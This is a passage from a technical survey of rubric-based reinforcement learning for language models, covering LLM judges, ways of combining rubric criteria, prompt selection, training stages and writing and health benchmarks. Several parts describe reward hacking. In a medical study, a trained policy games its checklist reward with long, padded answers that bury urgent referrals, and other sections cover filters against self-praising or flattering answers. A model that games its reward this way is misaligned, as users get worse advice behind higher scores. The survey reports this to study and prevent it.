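| Judge during training | LLMEval-Med | HealthBench |
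|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.8 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 71.8 | 62.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 79.5 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77.7 | 66.4 |

Larger judges produced better policies. Replacing the 30-billion-parameter judge with the 120-billion one added 3.9 points on HealthBench and 7.7 on LLMEval-Med, although the agreement test showed little difference between models of these sizes. A policy in training generates answers unlike those in a fixed sample, and it can learn to exploit any error that the judge makes consistently. Training with the weakest judge, which had 7 billion parameters, still gained 37.5 points on HealthBench, compared with 43.4 for gpt-oss-120B, the judge that Li and colleagues chose.

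Agreement among humans is also limited. HealthBench includes about 61,000 verdicts by physicians on whether answers meet 34 criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro against these verdicts, and the model's balanced F1 score was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. The average physician scored 0.65 against the other physicians. The gap was wider on criteria about how complex a response should be, where the model scored 0.45 and the average physician 0.57.

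Judges differ most where criteria call for interpretation. In *Autorubric*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash assessed reports from three research agents on 931 criteria. They agreed on 78.5% of verdicts (kappa 0.53). They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis but on only 14–15% of those about listing items or going into depth. Sonnet was also stricter, giving OpenAI's agent a mean score of 0.62 compared with Gemini's 0.77, but both judges ranked the three agents in the same order. A uniformly strict judge does little harm under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward.

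A single judge is much more consistent with itself. Yazdani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the same answers three times, and on average its verdicts differed from the majority verdict only 1.27% of the time. Asking the same judge again will therefore correct few of its mistakes. This fits Lambert's rule of thumb that a model's judgments have low noise and high bias.

Gunjal and colleagues argue that rubrics help small judges most. They took 3,027 health answers approved by clinicians and had a model write a subtly worse version of each. Judges of several sizes then rated both versions from 1 to 10. Giving the judges a rubric made all of them more likely to rate the better version higher, and the small ones improved most.

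Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies with different judges. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the policy scored 22.0% without rubrics and 26.7% with them. The gain was only 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter judge, 0.8 with a 32-billion-parameter one and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini, so the training evidence for the claim comes almost entirely from the smallest of the three sized judges. They attribute the benefit to dividing the rubric into yes-or-no criteria, but in these runs the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. The benefit must therefore have come from seeing the criteria rather than judging them separately.

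### Reading the verdict from inside a small model

A model's written verdict may not reflect everything it has computed about an answer. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of getting a verdict from the same small model:

- the model writes a verdict;
- a program compares the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the next word;
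- a probe, which is a simple linear classifier, reads the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt.

They trained the probe on verdicts from GPT-4o and left the language model itself unchanged.

On science answers, a model with 1.7 billion parameters had a macro-F1 score of 0.44 with written verdicts, 0.45 with word probabilities and 0.84 with the probe. Macro-F1 counts both verdicts equally and has a maximum of 1. A model with 8 billion parameters scored only 0.61 with written verdicts. The small model evidently represented whether an answer met a criterion, but its written verdicts did not reliably reflect this.

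Xie and colleagues then used the 1.7-billion-parameter probe as the reward for GRPO, and the policy's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. The score reached 0.594 when the reward came from the 8-billion-parameter judge's written verdicts, and judging took 10.7 times as long. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because the probe also gave a probability for each criterion, which produces fewer ties between rollouts than the larger judge's yes-or-no verdicts.

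The probe learned to imitate GPT-4o, so it will tend to copy GPT-4o's errors. In an audit of 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts, the researchers agreed with 90.9%, weighted by importance. Most disagreements concerned softer qualities such as completeness and clarity. A probe for eulogies would need reliable labels for these softer qualities, but the training run covered only science questions.

### Letting the judge do the adding

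Gunjal and colleagues compare two aggregation methods. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and a program computes the weighted sum. The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the answer with the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10, which the program rescales to between 0 and 1. The researchers instruct the judge to consider the criteria together and to give lower ratings to answers that violate several of them, but they don't give it a formula.

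Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weighted sums potentially "brittle" and hard to tune, but also easier to control and interpret. In a separate test, the importance labels made no useful difference. The trained model scored 38.8% on health prompts without the labels and 37.2% with them.

With implicit aggregation, a developer cannot see how much the invented naval career lowered eulogy A's rating, or whether the judge applied the same standard to the next rollout. Similar answers are also likely to tie, because only ten ratings are possible. Explicit aggregation records which criteria the policy keeps failing and can combine a judge's verdicts with those of program code. But it can also allow several small successes to offset one serious failure.

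### Rubicon's four additions

The policy might also write eulogy B, which uses only facts from the notes but retells no particular memory, runs too long and ends without addressing anyone. B meets only the first criterion and earns 5/12, or about 0.42, so the weighted sum ranks it below A. If these two were the whole group, GRPO would give A an advantage of +1 and B −1, and the policy would learn to write more eulogies with invented facts.

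Huang and colleagues treat the weighted sum as a baseline and describe four additions to it. The first is a veto, which cancels the rewards from all other dimensions when a response fails a critical one. With a veto on the first criterion, A earns 0, B keeps 0.42, and their advantages swap. A plain sum would give the same ranking only if the first criterion had a weight above 7, the total of the other three. In a rubric with 30 criteria, a weight that large would leave the rest with little influence.

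A veto also makes the judge's errors do more harm. If a rubric has five veto criteria and the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a good answer on each, about 23% of good answers will lose their whole reward. And if every rollout for a prompt fails a veto criterion, all the rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

The second addition is saturation, which reduces the extra credit for a dimension that is already good. Suppose one answer scores 5 for phrasing and 2 for empathy, while another scores 4 and 3. Both total 7. If scores above 4 earn nothing extra, the totals become 6 and 7, and the more balanced answer wins. (A saturated criterion, one that nearly all answers meet, is a separate matter.)

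Interaction terms make the value of one quality depend on another. For example, a rule could add the product of the two scores, which is 10 for the first answer and 12 for the second. It could also subtract points for a combination that works badly, such as jokes in a solemn speech.

Finally, non-linear shaping stretches the differences between high scores, which judges tend to bunch together. GRPO already does much of this when it divides by the standard deviation. For example, rewards of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Cubing the rewards first changes them only to −1.29, −0.50, +0.39 and +1.39. Shaping should matter more in groups where one rollout's score is far from the others.

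These examples are illustrations, because Huang and colleagues' August 2025 report on Rubicon gives a formula for the weighted sum but describes the four additions only in words. The only veto it describes in detail is a filter that guards against reward hacking by giving zero to answers that praise the user's question or themselves. The report includes no ablation that removes any of the additions, so it is impossible to tell how much they contributed to Rubicon's results.

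### When cheap criteria make up for a critical one

The best evidence against the plain sum comes from medicine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on RubricHub's medical prompts with the usual weighted sum, then measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each question, the same kind of measure as the training reward. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

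Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in a long text. Two judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the comparisons they decided.

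The researchers traced the problem to the reward by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, but deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. So a policy could drop the key advice, add a term from the checklist and still earn a higher reward.

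Their remedy, ProRubric, groups the criteria for a prompt into two to five dimensions. An answer earns a dimension's weight only if it meets all the criteria in it:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k D_k}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $D_k$ is 1 if the answer meets every criterion in dimension $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $W_k$ is the combined weight of those criteria. In practice, a model rewrites each dimension's criteria as a short description, and the judge gives one verdict on whether the answer meets it. Each description ends with a failure clause, which names a flaw, such as delaying urgent care, that rules out credit for the dimension whatever else the answer contains.

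This changes how much reward the policy gains by meeting a single criterion. In a plain sum, meeting a criterion always adds its share of the total, but in a ProRubric dimension it adds reward only if the policy also meets the dimension's other criteria. Suppose a dimension has three criteria and the policy meets each of the first two 90% of the time, independently. Meeting the third then adds the dimension's weight to the reward with a probability of 81%. If the policy meets each of the first two only 20% of the time, the probability is 4%.

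The researchers compared ProRubric with other changes to the reward. All the trained models in the table started from the same 4-billion-parameter model, and each figure is an average over three runs.

| Reward during training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
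| Original criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria with one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Tripling the weights of critical criteria and removing those of duplicates and formatting rules did not help. Shorter answers did not help much either. Every method that considered several criteria together recovered at least about a third of the loss. ProRubric did no better than Gunjal and colleagues' implicit aggregation, which needs no grouping or rewriting, so the medical results are better evidence for dropping the plain sum than for using ProRubric. In science, the rewriting did seem to matter, since ProRubric recovered 7.5 points and the methods that kept the original criteria recovered at most 3.2.

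All-or-nothing groups are also weaker than a veto. For the two eulogies, no way of grouping the four criteria puts B ahead. If the first criterion is in its own group, A can still earn up to 7 points from the others against B's 5. If it shares a group with another criterion, B earns nothing. A failure clause against invented facts can put B ahead, but only if A loses enough points. With a separate dimension for each criterion, a failure clause in the memory dimension would leave A with 4 points against B's 5. The same clause in the reading-time dimension would leave them tied.

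ProRubric's model also remained well below the untrained model on appropriateness. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which still adds up the dimensions, so extra material can still earn points. Supervised training on good answers from RubricHub, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the medical data itself was probably not the cause.

The pattern differed on more subjective tasks, where a comparable measure of appropriateness fell by 7.1 points in dialogue but rose by 16.0 in writing with the weighted sum. This may be partly because naming a checklist item without developing it earned almost nothing in writing. The researchers leave the question open and suggest that a policy trained on writing may work extra material into the text instead of tacking it on. ProRubric still scored higher than the weighted sum on two writing benchmarks, with 67.1 against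 64.6 on WritingBench and 37.7 against 35.0 on Creative Writing v3. The weighted sum therefore seems much less dangerous for stories than for medical advice, though it is probably not the best choice.

### Inferring quality from the pattern of verdicts

Rubric Response Theory, the method of Yazdani and colleagues, replaces the sum with a statistical estimate borrowed from educational testing. An examiner who knows which questions are hard can learn more from a student's pattern of right and wrong answers than from the total. The method treats each criterion as a test question and each rollout as a student with an unknown quality $z$. The probability that the rollout meets criterion $j$ is

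$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which a rollout has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination $a_j$ measures how sharply the criterion separates better rollouts from worse ones.

The reward is the value of $z$ that best fits all the verdicts, given a normal prior on quality centered at zero. Suppose a rubric has two criteria with equal weights and a discrimination of 1, one of medium difficulty ($b=0$) and one hard ($b=2$). One rollout meets only the medium criterion and another meets only the hard one, so a weighted sum gives both 0.5. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, the estimated quality is about 0.43 for the first rollout and 0.62 for the second. GRPO can then learn from this difference, which is absent from the weighted sum.

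A small network predicts the difficulty and discrimination of each criterion from its text and the prompt, so the method also works for new rubrics. As the policy improves, the method updates this network with the latest verdicts. The same estimates show which criteria are worth judging, which can reduce the number of judgments a long rubric needs.

Yazdani and colleagues tested the method on four collections of prompts, two in science, one in medicine and one more general. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the model trained with this method met a share of the criteria 1.7 percentage points higher than a model trained with the weighted sum. With two other policies, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had only one training run, and the reported confidence intervals do not account for variation between runs, so the 1.7-point difference could be partly due to chance.

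The method assumes that all the criteria in a rubric reflect one underlying quality. Arbitrary criteria should then count for less, because a rollout's scores on them correlate only weakly with its scores on the others. But a real virtue that rarely occurs with the others would also count for less. In fiction, ambiguity may be such a virtue, if stories that have it tend to score lower for clarity and payoff.

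The estimate also ignores the weights that the rubric's author assigned, so it does not account for one criterion being critical. If the four eulogy criteria had equal difficulty and discrimination, A would again win, because it meets three and B meets one. The main test measures how many criteria the answers meet, which is close to the coverage measure that rose in the medical study while the advice got worse. Two results suggest that the gains did not come from padding. Models trained with the estimate gave answers with a lower median length than models trained with the weighted sum in all 12 combinations of dataset and policy, and their average score on two outside benchmarks, HealthBench and ResearchQA, was 0.1 to 0.7 points higher.

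## Choosing prompts and ordering the training stages

GRPO learns from a prompt only if the prompt's rollouts earn different rewards. How much the rewards differ depends on the aggregation rule, the prompt, and what the policy can already do. Developers therefore have to decide which prompts to use and in what order.

### Keeping the middle of the score range

Huang and colleagues filter Rubicon's data before the first stage of reinforcement learning and again between stages. They start with a pool of prompts and rubrics drawn from their corpus of more than 900,000 items. The base model answers the prompts, judge models score the answers, and the researchers keep only the samples whose scores fall in a central band of the full distribution. About 5,000 samples eventually went into training.

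Prompts that are very easy or very hard for the policy provide little training signal. Suppose the policy meets a yes-or-no criterion 95% of the time. In a group of eight rollouts, there is a 66% chance that all eight meet it, in which case the criterion has no effect on the update. If the policy meets it half the time, the chance that all eight get the same verdict is below 1%. A criterion that the policy meets only 5% of the time is as uninformative as one it meets 95% of the time, because there is a 66% chance that all eight rollouts fail it.

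Total scores on a long rubric rarely tie exactly, so easy prompts can do harm, because GRPO magnifies small score differences that may be mostly judging errors. Very low scores can mean that the prompt or rubric is faulty, so Huang and colleagues leave out prompts that produce them. The testosterone question that Zhang and colleagues rejected is an example, since all four sample answers failed every criterion.

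Developers filter mathematics problems in a similar way. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI tested whether an earlier version of its large model Kimi K2 could solve each problem in several attempts, and kept the problems of moderate difficulty.

However, a middling score doesn't guarantee that a prompt is useful. If all eight rollouts meet the same half of the criteria, the prompt falls inside the band but still gives no signal. The spread of scores between rollouts would measure usefulness more directly. The filter also goes out of date as the policy improves, whereas the system in *DAPO* replaces uninformative prompts throughout training. Huang and colleagues don't give the limits of their band or report a run without the filter, so its contribution to Rubicon's results is unknown.

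### The seesaw effect

Huang and colleagues also trained two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, each on one kind of task. The version trained only on creativity and empathy gave better open-ended answers but lost 6.0 points on Collie, which tests writing under formal constraints, and 5.9 on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check. The version trained only on instruction-following lost 2.2 points on EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence. Huang and colleagues call this trade-off the seesaw effect.

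Rewards for one kind of task can easily work against the other. A rubric for empathy gives no points for keeping to a word limit, so a policy that writes a warmer letter by running over the limit earns more. Huang and colleagues report that training on both kinds of task together often lowered overall performance. They therefore split the training into two stages:

1. The first stage teaches the policy to follow instructions and constraints reliably, using programmatic checks and fixed rubrics with several dimensions.
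2. The second stage moves to creative, social and other open-ended tasks. Its rubrics draw on high-quality reference answers or contain criteria that stronger models wrote for each prompt.

Huang and colleagues call this schedule a pragmatic way to reduce the problem and do not claim it is a definitive solution. Their caution is justified, because the published figures show only that a model gets worse at things it isn't trained on. Training on both at once is an obvious remedy, but they give no numbers for the mixed runs in which they saw it fail.

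The finished Rubicon model gained 4.5 points on Collie and 6.2 on EQ-Bench 3, and lost 1.85 on IFEval. So it handled formal constraints much better than the version trained only on creativity and empathy. But it was also trained on instruction-following tasks, and the improvement could come from those tasks rather than from the order of training. Training on the same samples in random order would distinguish the two explanations.

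Training for different objectives in sequence can also gradually degrade earlier skills, as *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large Chinese model, warns. Its developers added a final stage of on-policy distillation to recover those skills. In this stage, the model is a student, and its teachers are copies saved at the end of earlier stages. The student answers prompts from a teacher's training set, and the update moves its probability for each token in the answer toward the teacher's. This gives feedback on every token and doesn't require a large group of rollouts for comparison. Huang and colleagues describe no such stage for Rubicon, and its small loss on IFEval may be a mild case of the same problem.

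### Fine-tuning first, then training by domain

Before any reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues used RubricHub's rubrics to select examples for the policy to imitate. GPT-5.1, a much stronger writer than the policy, wrote six answers to each prompt, and a judge scored them against the rubric. They kept the best answer if it earned more than 60% of the points, and otherwise dropped the prompt. They then fine-tuned the policy on about 30,000 of these answers.

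Choosing from more candidates produced better training examples. When Li and colleagues raised the number of answers per prompt from 1 to 12, the average rubric score of the chosen answers rose from 63.5 to 79.5. The HealthBench score of the model trained on them rose less, from 43.6 to 48.8.

The second step was reinforcement learning, which Li and colleagues ran separately for medicine, science, instruction-following, writing and chat. This prevents conflicts between domains because no model has to learn all five, but a developer who wants one general assistant still has to combine the models. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-14B, starting from the pretrained model.

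| Benchmark | Domain | Pretrained | Fine-tuning only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Medicine | 22.8 | 44.4 | 66.2 | 69.3 |
| LLMEval-Med | Medicine | 50.3 | 67.3 | 79.5 | 83.2 |
| IFEval | Instructions | 49.5 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 92.6 |
| IFBench | Instructions | 16.4 | 21.4 | 37.1 | 51.4 |
| WritingBench | Writing | 44.9 | 72.3 | 76.3 | 79.4 |
| Creative Writing v3 | Writing | 36.0 | 66.9 | 62.9 | 70.4 |
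| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 38.8 | 45.8 | 58.4 | 58.5 |
| ResearchQA | Science | 54.9 | 74.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | Chat | 5.2 | 34.9 | 65.6 | 74.4 |

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning gave the best score on every benchmark, but the gain over reinforcement learning alone varied widely. It was 14.3 points on IFBench and 8.8 on Arena-Hard, but only 0.1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with definite answers.

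Li and colleagues write that reinforcement learning alone beat fine-tuning alone in every domain, but on Creative Writing v3 reinforcement learning alone scored 62.9 and fine-tuning alone 66.9. The combination scored 70.4. Fine-tuning may have done better than reinforcement learning here because a policy that imitates GPT-5.1's stories also picks up qualities that no criterion mentions, such as rhythm, while reinforcement learning rewards only what the rubric covers. Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria miss a good deal in fiction.

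Other results suggest that this advantage is not general. With the 4-billion-parameter version of the model, fine-tuning scored 39.6 on Creative Writing v3, almost the same as the 40.0 for reinforcement learning. When Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on about 26,000 RubricHub answers in *RISE-RL*, the model's score fell from 64.9 to 60.6. They started from the released assistant, which already wrote fairly good stories, whereas Li and colleagues started from the pretrained model. Imitation may therefore help mainly when the model has not yet learned to write good answers.

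### Showing the policy part of the rubric

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the policy sometimes does, so a criterion that every rollout fails provides no training signal. *Writer-R1* puts the whole rubric in the policy's prompt, so the policy at least has a description of what to try. Hou and colleagues show the policy only the criteria it keeps failing and later remove them.

Their method begins with an ordinary group of rollouts. It ranks each criterion by its weight multiplied by the number of rollouts that missed it. Suppose two of eight eulogies invent facts (weight 5), six retell no specific memory (weight 3) and all eight fail to address the mourners (weight 2). The products are 10, 18 and 16, so the criterion for retelling a specific memory ranks first. The method then adds at most five of the highest-ranked criteria to the prompt as hints, and the policy writes another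 group of eulogies.

A hint may improve one quality at the expense of others, so the judge scores the new eulogies on the complete rubric. The method keeps only those that beat the average of the unaided group. It then removes the hints and calculates how likely the policy would have been to write each token of the remaining eulogies without them. If that probability is $p$, the token adds this amount to the training loss, before weighting:

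$$-\log\frac{p}{p+\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 0.1$$

Ordinary imitation uses $-\log p$, which pushes up the log-probability of every token equally hard. Here a token with a probability of 90% gets only a tenth of that push, while a token with a probability of 5% gets two thirds, so the policy learns mostly from the parts of the eulogy it would not have written unaided. Eulogies also count for more the further they beat the average.

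Hou and colleagues turn the hints off when they stop giving much of an advantage, and continue training with ordinary GRPO. A comparison run on writing prompts kept the hints throughout, and its score eventually fell 2.8 points from its peak.

On Creative Writing v3, this method raised Qwen3-14B's score from 64.9 to 71.0. That is 6.0 points above ordinary rubric training, which must therefore have barely changed the score. Li and colleagues got 62.9 with reinforcement learning alone, slightly below the 64.6 they measured for the released assistant. These two separate experiments suggest that rubric rewards alone do little to improve this model's fiction beyond what its original developer achieved. Both used RubricHub's prompts and criteria, so another rubric bank might give better results.

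Training with hints beat ordinary rubric training by an average of 3.3 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and 1.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model across eight benchmarks in writing, chat, health and science. Generating and judging the extra rollouts takes time, but the added training time does not seem to explain the gain. When each method was given about 21 hours of training, the smaller model averaged 59.4 on two writing benchmarks with hints and 58.2 without.

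Hou and colleagues also tested several of the method's design choices on the smaller model. In writing, giving five missed criteria as hints worked better than giving one, ten or all of them. In science, choosing criteria by both weight and failures averaged 63.1 on two benchmarks, compared with 60.5 for weight alone and 59.5 for random choice. The benchmark average was 60.4 when the method also learned from hinted answers that scored no higher than the unaided answers did on average.

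Separating hinted from unaided rollouts may matter most for stories. An earlier method, RuscaRL, puts both in the same GRPO group. The hinted rollouts raise the group's average, so a decent unaided story can get a negative advantage. The policy may also learn behavior that depends on seeing the hints. In Hou and colleagues' comparison, RuscaRL raised Qwen3-14B's score on Arena-Hard from 21.1 to 46.0 but lowered its Creative Writing v3 score from 64.9 to 42.8. When they mixed the two kinds of rollout in one group in their own method, the smaller model did worse on all four writing and health benchmarks they checked.

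*OPD Before RL* (2026) proposes showing the rubric to a teacher model instead. The policy answers without seeing the criteria, and the teacher then gives its own probabilities for each next token. The policy learns to match these probabilities, so it gets detailed guidance even if none of its answers meets a criterion. Imitation does not directly maximise the rubric score and eventually stops helping, so a second stage trains the policy using GRPO with the usual rubric reward.

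### Rubric rewards in production models

Some companies also use rubric rewards to train the models they release. For Kimi K2, Moonshot used them for creative writing and open-ended questions. K2 itself acts as the judge and ranks its own rollouts by comparing them in pairs, as the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* explains. It consults three kinds of rubric:

- core rubrics for the values Moonshot wants in an assistant;
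- prescriptive rubrics meant to prevent reward hacking;
- rubrics that Moonshot's data team wrote for particular kinds of instruction.

Moonshot can mark some rubrics as mandatory, but K2 otherwise weighs them against its own judgment, so there is no fixed formula for combining the criteria. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trained K2 as a judge on a mixture of preference datasets. During reinforcement learning, it keeps updating the judge on rollouts from tasks with checkable answers, which is meant to make the judge more reliable on stories too. Moonshot credits this setup with better creative writing, among other things, but gives no figures for the effect of the rubrics alone.

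Unlike Huang and colleagues, Moonshot trained K2 on these tasks together. To limit forgetting, it added a second training objective that has the model imitate hand-picked examples. It also made token choices more random early in training, so that the model would try more varied approaches to creative writing, and reduced the randomness later.

For the next version, K2.5, Moonshot extended rubric-based judging to coding agents, search agents and the documents and other artifacts the model produces. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes judges that assess qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and appearance, in addition to rewards from programmatic checks. Moonshot used several alternative rubrics for different tasks to keep the policy from adapting to a single one. Kimi (2026) has since announced K3 but left the details of its training to a separate technical report.

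For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek went further and replaced conventional reward models with rubric-guided data and a judge that reasons about the answer (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). As with K2, the policy is its own judge. DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train the policy's judging and writing together, and says that this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.

DeepSeek also changed how it combines skills. Its previous model went through a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. For V4, the company trained specialists in separate domains, each with fine-tuning followed by GRPO, and then merged more than ten of them into one model by on-policy distillation. The merged model $\pi_\theta$ minimises

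$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is a specialist, $w_i$ is its weight, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the merged model's token probabilities are from the specialist's. The model learns from its own answers, and the training aims to draw on the specialist relevant to each task. This adds the merging step that Li and colleagues' separate training leaves out. DeepSeek says it largely avoids the loss of performance that often comes with mixed reinforcement learning, which is some independent support for the seesaw effect. Moonshot's joint training suggests, on the other hand, that developers can manage the conflict without separate stages or specialists.

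Some developers still avoid judges altogether. Mellum 2, for example, is trained only on prompts whose answers a program can check. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), this removes the need for a reward model, whose noise could overwhelm the useful signal. Developers who need to train on stories or advice can't use this approach.

The company reports give little information about how much rubrics improve a large model, but Zhang and colleagues tested this on GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters. Training it for 90 steps with their prompts and rubrics raised its score from 40.2 to 51.6 on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts and from 58.8 to 63.6 on the hard prompts. Nearly all the gain on the hard prompts came in the first 50 steps, but more than half of the gain in creative writing came in the last 40. Stopping training when the average score levels off could therefore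 be too early for creative writing.

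## Benchmarks for writing, conversation and the humanities

Most of the gains described so far are in benchmark scores, and on the more subjective benchmarks another language model assigns those scores. Huang and colleagues measure Rubicon's main result on seven benchmarks: two for writing, one for emotional intelligence, one for judging writing, and three for following instructions. Later research on rubrics also relies heavily on HealthBench, which is not among the seven.

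### Creative Writing v3

Three of the seven benchmarks come from EQ-Bench, a project of the developer Samuel Paech. One of them, Creative Writing v3, gives a model 32 prompts and has it write three texts for each. A judge model scores each text against a rubric, and the final score is the average, out of 100. LLM Stats' page *Creative Writing v3*, which collects published results, lists humour, romance, spatial awareness and unusual perspectives among the areas the benchmark covers.

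The judge also compares texts by different models in pairs. The wins and losses give each model an Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess. Under the usual formula, a model rated $d$ points above another should win with a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Elo ratings have no maximum, and they say nothing about quality except in relation to the other models in the pool.

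LLM Stats evidently mixes the two kinds of score in its ranking of 13 models. Grok-4.1 Thinking is first at 1721.9 (displayed as "172190.0%"), evidently an Elo rating, and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 is third at 87.5%, evidently a rubric score. Their order therefore doesn't show which model is better. Rubicon's 81.89 is a rubric score.

With only 32 prompts, chance can also affect the scores. If a model's scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points, its average has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{32}$, or about 1.8 points, and the difference between two models could have a standard error of about 2.5 points. Under that assumption, Rubicon's gain of 4.1 points over its base model suggests a real improvement but could be partly due to chance.

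### EQ-Bench 3

EQ-Bench 3 tests emotional intelligence, mostly through role-play over several turns. The scenarios include parenting problems, quarrels between partners and tension at work. Before each reply, the model must describe what it and the other people are thinking and feeling. At the end, it reviews its own performance. In other tasks, it reads a transcript and explains what is going on between the speakers.

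EQ-Bench's default judge is Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025. There are two scoring methods. The cheaper one costs about $1.50 per run. The judge marks each scenario from 0 to 20 on several criteria, and the software converts the result to a score out of 100. The other method costs $10 to $20. The judge compares two models' transcripts of the same scenario and decides which is better, and by how much, on each of eight dimensions. These include empathy, depth of insight, and whether the model validated or challenged the other person when the scene called for it. The margins determine an Elo rating. The software shortens long transcripts before the comparison to limit the advantage of length.

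EQ-Bench describes the Elo method as much better at telling models apart, especially the strongest ones. Huang and colleagues report a score of 79.55 for Rubicon, which must come from the cheaper scoring method, because an Elo rating on this leaderboard would be in the hundreds or thousands.

An Elo ranking can also appear more reliable than the judgments it is based on. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) examined popular benchmarks that use model judges and tested whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its own scores on the separate criteria. Many widely used judges did not follow the scheme they were given, and converting their verdicts into Elo-style ratings hid the problem. EQ-Bench 3 could have a similar problem because one of its eight dimensions is "Overall EQ", a general impression that the judge can form without reference to the other seven.

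### Judgemark v2

Judgemark tests how well a model judges creative writing, and the model being tested writes no stories at all. In the original version, described on EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs*, it reads 19 texts by each of 19 other models and marks every text on 36 narrow criteria. That comes to 361 texts and about 13,000 marks. The final score is the average of four quantities, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

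- the correlation between the judge's scores for the 19 models and their standing on two existing leaderboards;
- a second correlation that considers only the order of the models;
- a statistic comparing the differences between models with the scatter within each model's texts;
- the overall spread of the judge's scores.

The two leaderboards are EQ-Bench's own and LMSYS Arena, where the public votes on chatbot answers. Half of the score therefore rewards a judge for agreeing with general rankings of models, and the other half for separating the models clearly. No part of the score compares the judge's ratings with those of people who read the same stories. Huang and colleagues used version 2, which has the same purpose but may combine the parts differently.

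Judgemark accounts for more than a third of Rubicon's headline result, an average gain of 5.2 points across seven benchmarks. Rubicon scored 69.2 on it and its base model 56.2, by far the largest gain on any of the seven. Huang and colleagues mention "high-quality critic development" as an aim of their first training stage, which may explain the improvement. The higher score isn't evidence that Rubicon writes better, though a better critic could be useful, for example to score the next model's rollouts.

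A model's writing and its taste can change separately. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared models at successive stages of training, both as writers and as judges. The researchers showed a judge two stories written for the same prompt and recorded the probability that it would choose each one. They then tested whether the judge tended to choose the more predictable story. A base model from the same family as the story's writer calculated predictability, and the judge always came from a different family. Post-training made the models' own writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable stories.

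### WritingBench and HealthBench

WritingBench, which Wu and colleagues released in 2025, covers much more than fiction. Its requests come from six domains, including literature, academic work, business, law and advertising. A language model writes five criteria for each request, and a judge scores the answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion. A high score mostly shows that a model can write competent documents on request.

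HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health, and the model writes the next reply in each. A judge model decides which of the physicians' criteria the reply meets, and the score is a weighted sum in which faults count as negative points. For rubrics of this kind, *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), an automatic rubric generator unrelated to Rubicon, divides that sum by the total positive points available. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for advising a visit to a doctor and 3 for explaining a symptom, and subtracts 4 for a wrong dose. A reply that advises the visit but doesn't explain the symptom and gives a wrong dose scores $(5-4)/8$, or 12.5%.

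In January 2026, Li and colleagues published a comparison that includes three of these benchmarks. They took GPT-5's scores and Gemini's two writing scores from published reports or leaderboards. The last three models in the table were trained on rubrics.

| Model | Creative Writing v3 | WritingBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 84.0 | 83.9 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81.5 | 78.5 | 49.3 |
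| DeepSeek V3.1 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 50.8 |
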